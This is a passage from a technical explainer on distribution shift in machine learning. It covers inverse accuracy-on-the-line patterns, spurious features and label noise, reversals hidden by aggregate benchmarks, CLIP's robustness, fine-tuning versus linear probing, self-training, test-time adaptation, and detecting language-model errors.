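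The inverse pattern was clearer when Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalised them for relying on the same features. Target accuracy then rose with source accuracy up to a point and fell after it. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse patterns to some extent. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because the models they chose were too similar. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the networks trained for ten passes through the data on one graph, the points formed a vertical band and the inverse trend disappeared.

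A small example shows how the same shift can produce both a rising and a falling line. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, a stable feature has mean 2y in both domains, and a spurious feature has mean y in the source but −y in the target. The other features are pure noise, and every feature has variance 1. The best linear classifier for the source gives the first two features weights in the ratio 2:1 and ignores the noise. Its accuracy is 98.7% on the source and 91.0% on the target.

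Among models that keep this ratio but put different amounts of weight on the noise, better source models are also better target models, because the noise reduces both accuracies in proportion on the probit scale. A model with half the best source model's probit values is right 86.8% of the time on the source and 74.9% on the target. Models that ignore the noise can still differ in how much they use the spurious feature. One that does not use it is right 97.7% of the time in both domains, while the best source model is one point more accurate on the source but almost seven points less accurate on the target.

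The slope therefore depends on how the data shift and how the models differ. Models trained on different amounts of data probably differ mostly in how well they have learned all the features, which would explain many of the rising lines. Among models that have learned the task well, differences in their use of unstable features matter more. Source and target accuracy can conflict even if the spurious feature doesn't reverse completely. If its mean in the target were y/2, target accuracy would first rise from 97.7% to 98.0% and then fall to 97.8% as the models approached the source optimum.

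Noisy labels can make models rely more on unstable features. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously linked to the label. With clean labels, source and target accuracy rose together. When they added label noise with probability one half and trained the networks until every label was fitted, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relation was still positive, but weaker, among networks whose training stopped before they fitted every noisy label. Experiments on coloured digits also found a positive relation with little label noise and a negative one with a lot.

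The proposed mechanism is that a model memorises wrong labels by giving weight to *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the true label. This may hardly affect source accuracy, but a shift in those features can change many predictions at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of −1 to each of 1,000 nuisance features, and the shift adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 to each feature. The classifier's score falls by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. By the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, a correctly classified input with a positive score of 20 or less has at least a 96% chance of being misclassified after the shift.

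More data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels has more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In simulations with label noise, source accuracy kept improving as the dataset grew, but target accuracy fell.

The theorem requires the shift to move the inputs against the model's weights. If the weights in the example had random signs, the shift would typically change the average score by about 3, which is small compared with the score's spread of 32. The theorem is also compatible with the finding that extra parameters help, because the inputs in the random-feature analysis have mean zero in both domains, so the shift doesn't move the average input.

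### Averages that hide a reversal

Overall target accuracy can rise with source accuracy even as accuracy falls on part of the target, or even most of it. Suppose a new model raises source accuracy from 80% to 90%. On three quarters of the target, its accuracy falls from 74% to 72%, and on the rest it rises from 50% to 80%. Overall target accuracy still rises from 68% to 74%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard benchmarks for such cases in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for the subset of target examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy correlates most negatively with source accuracy. The table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

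| Dataset | Approximate share of target examples |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 75% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 50% |
| Tissue slides, two new hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Objects photographed for another collection | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras in a new place | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images.

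A search for negative correlations can produce them by chance, so the team measured each correlation on models that had not been used to choose the subset. The correlations stayed negative even when the two groups of models had different kinds of architecture, although their strength changed. The correlation remained positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the selected examples are not simply the hardest ones.

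It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a condition recorded as "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the whole target. That difference is too small for a hospital to identify which patients are at risk. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language and vision models to describe the subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable. The correlation of −0.60 also shows only the direction of the relation, not how much accuracy patients lose when a hospital chooses the better source model.

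These results affect how to read the benchmarks on which ordinary training was hard to beat. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* shows that a benchmark can test whether a model avoids spurious features only if their link to the label reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the target. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive linear relationship between source and target accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) find in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks do show one, and conclude that overall scores on these benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing spurious features.

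## Pretraining, fine-tuning and self-training under shift

For years, new training algorithms produced hardly any ImageNet classifiers above the accuracy line. Large pretrained models were the first to score clearly above it. In many applications, developers now pretrain a network on a very large dataset, with or without labels, and then adapt it to a particular task using a much smaller labelled dataset (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, *Transferability in Deep Learning*, 2022).

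CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, drew attention to this effect. It learned to match 400 million images with their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled examples for the task. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, but CLIP loses about 6.

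### Effective robustness

*Effective robustness* is the amount by which a model's target accuracy exceeds what its source accuracy predicts:

effective robustness of f = acc_Q(f) − t(acc_P(f)),

where t(a) is the target accuracy on the line for ordinary models with source accuracy a. If ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet reach 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

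CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the phrases used for classification, and the loss function. Earlier experiments on the accuracy line had already ruled out the number of images.

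To test the effect of captions, the team recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both networks followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

The team also trained a network without a language model. They pretrained it on 15 million Flickr photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs and their captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, whereas networks pretrained with similar losses on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness.

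Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training images. Their experiments show that the choice of dataset matters, but they don't establish that diversity is the reason, because Flickr and ImageNet also differ in other ways.

### Test-like images in the training data

Sketches are out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but the web contains many sketches. LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION images classified up to 69% of sketches correctly when its training data contained duplicates of them, but 35% when the data contained nothing similar.

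In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how much of CLIP's advantage depends on such images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million training images. They then retrained CLIP from scratch.

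Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same source accuracy would score about 14%, roughly 36 points below the original model, and the deleted images account for only about 5 of those points. Repeating the procedure for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

The remaining advantage does not show that CLIP can recognise sketches without having seen any. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar dog sketches but left sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every sketch, partly because it is unclear whether tattoos or small drawings on photographed objects should count as sketches.

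### Connecting domains without aligning them

*Contrastive pretraining* alters images, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring them, and teaches a network to give similar features to versions of the same image and different features to versions of different images. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, pretrained networks this way on unlabelled source and target images, then fine-tuned them on labelled source images. Unlike the alignment methods, this procedure has no term that makes the domains look the same.

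Their explanation of why it can work uses four images: a clock sketch, a clock photo, a butterfly sketch and a butterfly photo. A tight crop can make a clock hard to tell from a butterfly, and removing colour can make a photo look like a sketch. Suppose one of two altered versions of an image looks like a clock sketch. In our first numerical case, the other looks like a clock sketch 60% of the time, a clock photo 20%, a butterfly sketch 15% and a butterfly photo 5%.

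The pretraining loss is smallest when the features reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible. With three features per image, the network keeps the three strongest of four patterns (the leading eigenvectors of the table of probabilities). In the second case, the clock photo has a probability of 5%, the butterfly sketch 20% and the butterfly photo 15%.

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength, first case | Strength, second case |
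|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the network drops the mixed pattern. The two labelled sketches then differ only in the class feature, so the maximum-margin classifier uses that feature and also classifies both photos correctly. In the second case, the network drops the class pattern and keeps the mixed one, so the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies both photos.

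The method therefore works if altering an image is more likely to change only its class or only its domain than to change both, and most likely to change neither. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes, with an error that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of images per class in each domain. The theorem assumes that the probability of a link between two images depends only on their classes and domains, which ignores differences between images within a class.

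To check the condition on real images, they trained classifiers to distinguish altered images from two groups and treated a high error as a sign that the groups were strongly connected. On DomainNet, which includes sketches, paintings, clip art and photographs, the error was 27% for the same class in different domains, 33% for different classes in the same domain, and 25% when both class and domain differed. The condition therefore held, but narrowly.

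The table compares target accuracy for three methods that used the same strong image alterations.

| Shift | Ordinary source training | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| 17 classes of living things, new subgroups | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| 30 classes, new subgroups | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

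On DomainNet, a classifier using the pretrained features could tell the domains apart with 8% error, compared with 14% using DANN's features. If H is rich enough to include such a classifier, half the divergence is at least 0.84, so the distance bound is almost uninformative for the pretrained features, even though they transfer about as well as DANN's.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

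After pretraining, a developer can either fine-tune the whole network or freeze the features and train only the last layer, which is called *linear probing*. Fine-tuning usually gives higher source accuracy. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues show in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning can also make the model worse on the target.

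Suppose the true rule is y = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 0 and should be 1. In all the labelled source examples, x₂ is 0.

- **Linear probing** changes only v. It reaches 1, and the model is right everywhere.
- **Full fine-tuning** changes v and the feature together. The gradient for the coefficient of x₂ is always zero because x₂ is 0 in the training data, so only the coefficient of x₁ changes. Training stops when the source predictions are right, with v = 0.71 and a feature of x₁ + 0.71x₂. The model is now 0.71x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

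If we train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything, the source error is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so the feature does not change.

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the target error that holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. In this example, with target inputs of variance 1 in each direction, the bound on the root mean squared error is 0.18, and the final error is 0.21. The theorem applies to two-layer linear networks and assumes that the training data leave many directions uncovered, that the target has inputs in those directions, and that the pretrained features are nearly ideal. When the features are imperfect, they also prove that full fine-tuning does better on the source under mild conditions.

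They tested the three procedures on ten shifts, using several pretrained networks. The averages cover six source datasets and ten targets.

| Procedure | Source, average | Target, average | DomainNet target | Newly collected CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

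Linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The two exceptions were new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that closely resembled the originals, as the theory would suggest. The measured features support the theory less strongly. In the linear model, fine-tuning does not move features at all in directions the source data doesn't cover, but on one dataset it moved the features of target images by 0.0167 on average, almost as much as those of source images (0.0188). Training the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network cut both movements by a factor of almost 20.

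### Self-training

*Self-training* uses a model's predictions on unlabelled target inputs as pseudo-labels and trains a new model on them. If the first model is wrong about most of the target, the new model learns those mistakes. Proofs that self-training helps therefore need assumptions that limit the first model's error.

One such assumption is that the distribution changes gradually and unlabelled data are available from each stage. Suppose that class 0 lies between −3 and −1 and class 1 between 1 and 3, and a classifier puts its cut-off at 0. In the target distribution, both classes have moved 4 to the right. The classifier now labels every input 1, and retraining on those labels leaves its predictions unchanged. But if unlabelled data are available after every move of 0.8, the previous cut-off still separates the classes at each stage. Retraining on the labels it assigns moves the cut-off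 to the middle of the gap, so it reaches 4 after five rounds without mislabelling any inputs.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove a general version for linear classifiers in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They assume that class frequencies stay the same, that some classifier separates the classes well at every stage, and that no step moves inputs further than the margin between the classes. Their bound on the loss at least doubles with each step, so an initial loss of 0.1% gives a bound above 100% after ten steps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) prove a bound that grows only about linearly with the number of steps.

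Another approach assumes *expansion*, which means that any small set of images from one class has neighbours that are together several times as common as the set itself. Two images are neighbours if small alterations can make them look alike. If the pseudo-labels are wrong for a few cat images, most of those images' neighbours have correct labels, so a new model that gives neighbours the same label can correct the mistakes.

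*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which self-training corrects errors in its pseudo-labels. For example, suppose that the neighbours of any small set of examples in a class are at least five times as common as the set itself and always share its true label, and that at most a fifth of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong. The best model by the paper's training criterion then makes at most half as many mistakes as the pseudo-labels. If a new breed of cat forms an isolated cluster that the first model labels "dog", this expansion condition fails, and nothing in the training criterion favours correcting the label. Without target labels, nobody can verify that the pseudo-labels are accurate enough for the guarantee to hold.

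### Adapting during use

*Test-time adaptation* updates a model while it is in use, without the source data. For each batch of target inputs, Tent (Wang, Shelhamer et al., 2021) recomputes the averages and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal features, then adjusts each feature's scale and offset to reduce the entropy of the predictions. Moving a two-class prediction from 70% to 99% confidence lowers its entropy from 0.61 to 0.06. Tent improved accuracy on images with artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions.

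A model with lower entropy is more confident but not necessarily more accurate. A model that predicts "cat" with certainty for every image has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so minimising entropy can produce a useless model. Niu, Wu and colleagues found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) that models could collapse in this way. Adaptation was unstable when batches were small, mixed several kinds of shift or had unbalanced classes. If a batch contains only cats, for example, subtracting the batch's average also removes the features that cats share.

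*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods over long periods of changing corruption. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Periodically resetting the model to its original state matched or outperformed the earlier methods. Resetting limits how long errors can accumulate, but it does not guarantee that adaptation helps between resets.

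### What a few target labels add

A few target labels can do more if the shift is simple. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, study linear prediction when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes the features of a scan. With d features and n target labels, no method that uses only target data can guarantee an excess squared error below a constant times

Var(y) · min(d/n, 1),

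even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs. With 1,000 features, a learner therefore needs on the order of 1,000 labels before it can guarantee any real progress.

Source data can reduce the number of target labels needed if the process that generates the data has changed in only r ways. Ha and Chen give methods for three kinds of change: new sources of variation that affect the inputs and possibly the label, a few changed links between features, and changes in how the label affects the features. With n target labels and enough other data, the part of each method's error that depends on n scales with r/n instead of d/n, up to constant or logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a ratio of 0.1 requires 10,000 target labels when d = 1,000 but only 100 when r = 10.

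In a small example, three features have means that shift between the source and target domains. A method that uses source labels and aligns the average prediction across domains gives them coefficients of 0.173, 0.217 and 0.261, while the best target coefficients are all 0.25. The difference is proportional to (7, 3, −1). This direction can be found from the unlabelled inputs, so target labels are needed only to determine how far to move the coefficients along it.

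The three methods assume different kinds of change, so choosing the wrong one can lose the advantage. If the kind of change is unknown, Ha and Chen suggest fine-tuning from several starting points and using a small set of held-out target labels to choose between the results. The number of labels needed for this choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting points. Their theorems cover squared error and linear models, not the deep networks in the other experiments.

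### Language models

Developers pretrain language models on so much text that it is hard to say which inputs are out of distribution. One alternative is to predict when a model will answer incorrectly. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to do this from a language model's internal activations. The network can make its prediction before the language model has written an answer. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct.

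The detector was tested under shift by training it on one of four question-answering datasets and evaluating it on the others, using a fixed layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Most AUROC values were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. The datasets include trivia, search queries and multiple-choice questions on professional subjects, but all have short reference answers. A threshold set on one dataset may also fail on another even when the AUROC is good, as the London mammography study showed.

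Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, try to locate where a transformer's ability to generalise ends. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs a model's activations from a small number of learned features. Their score for an input is

(reconstruction error)/s + Σᵢ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error in training, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature that was active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, while one that was active half the time adds nothing.

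Because real pretraining data are varied, the researchers first trained a small transformer on simple stories without typing errors. Adding an error to every word activated nearly 30% more features. They then tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with typing errors added. With errors in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The researchers could inspect activations only in Llama, where the number of active features rose as accuracy fell. This is a correlation, so the extra features may not have caused the wrong answers.

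Neither method has a guarantee for new kinds of question. Bounds based on density ratios or divergences are hard to apply to language models because the pretraining distribution is rarely available and the answers are open-ended. A permutation test on internal activations still controls false alarms under the conditions given earlier, but it detects a change in the prompts, not an increase in errors. Hoeffding's inequality also still applies, so correctly graded answers to a random sample of target questions can bound a fixed model's error rate.
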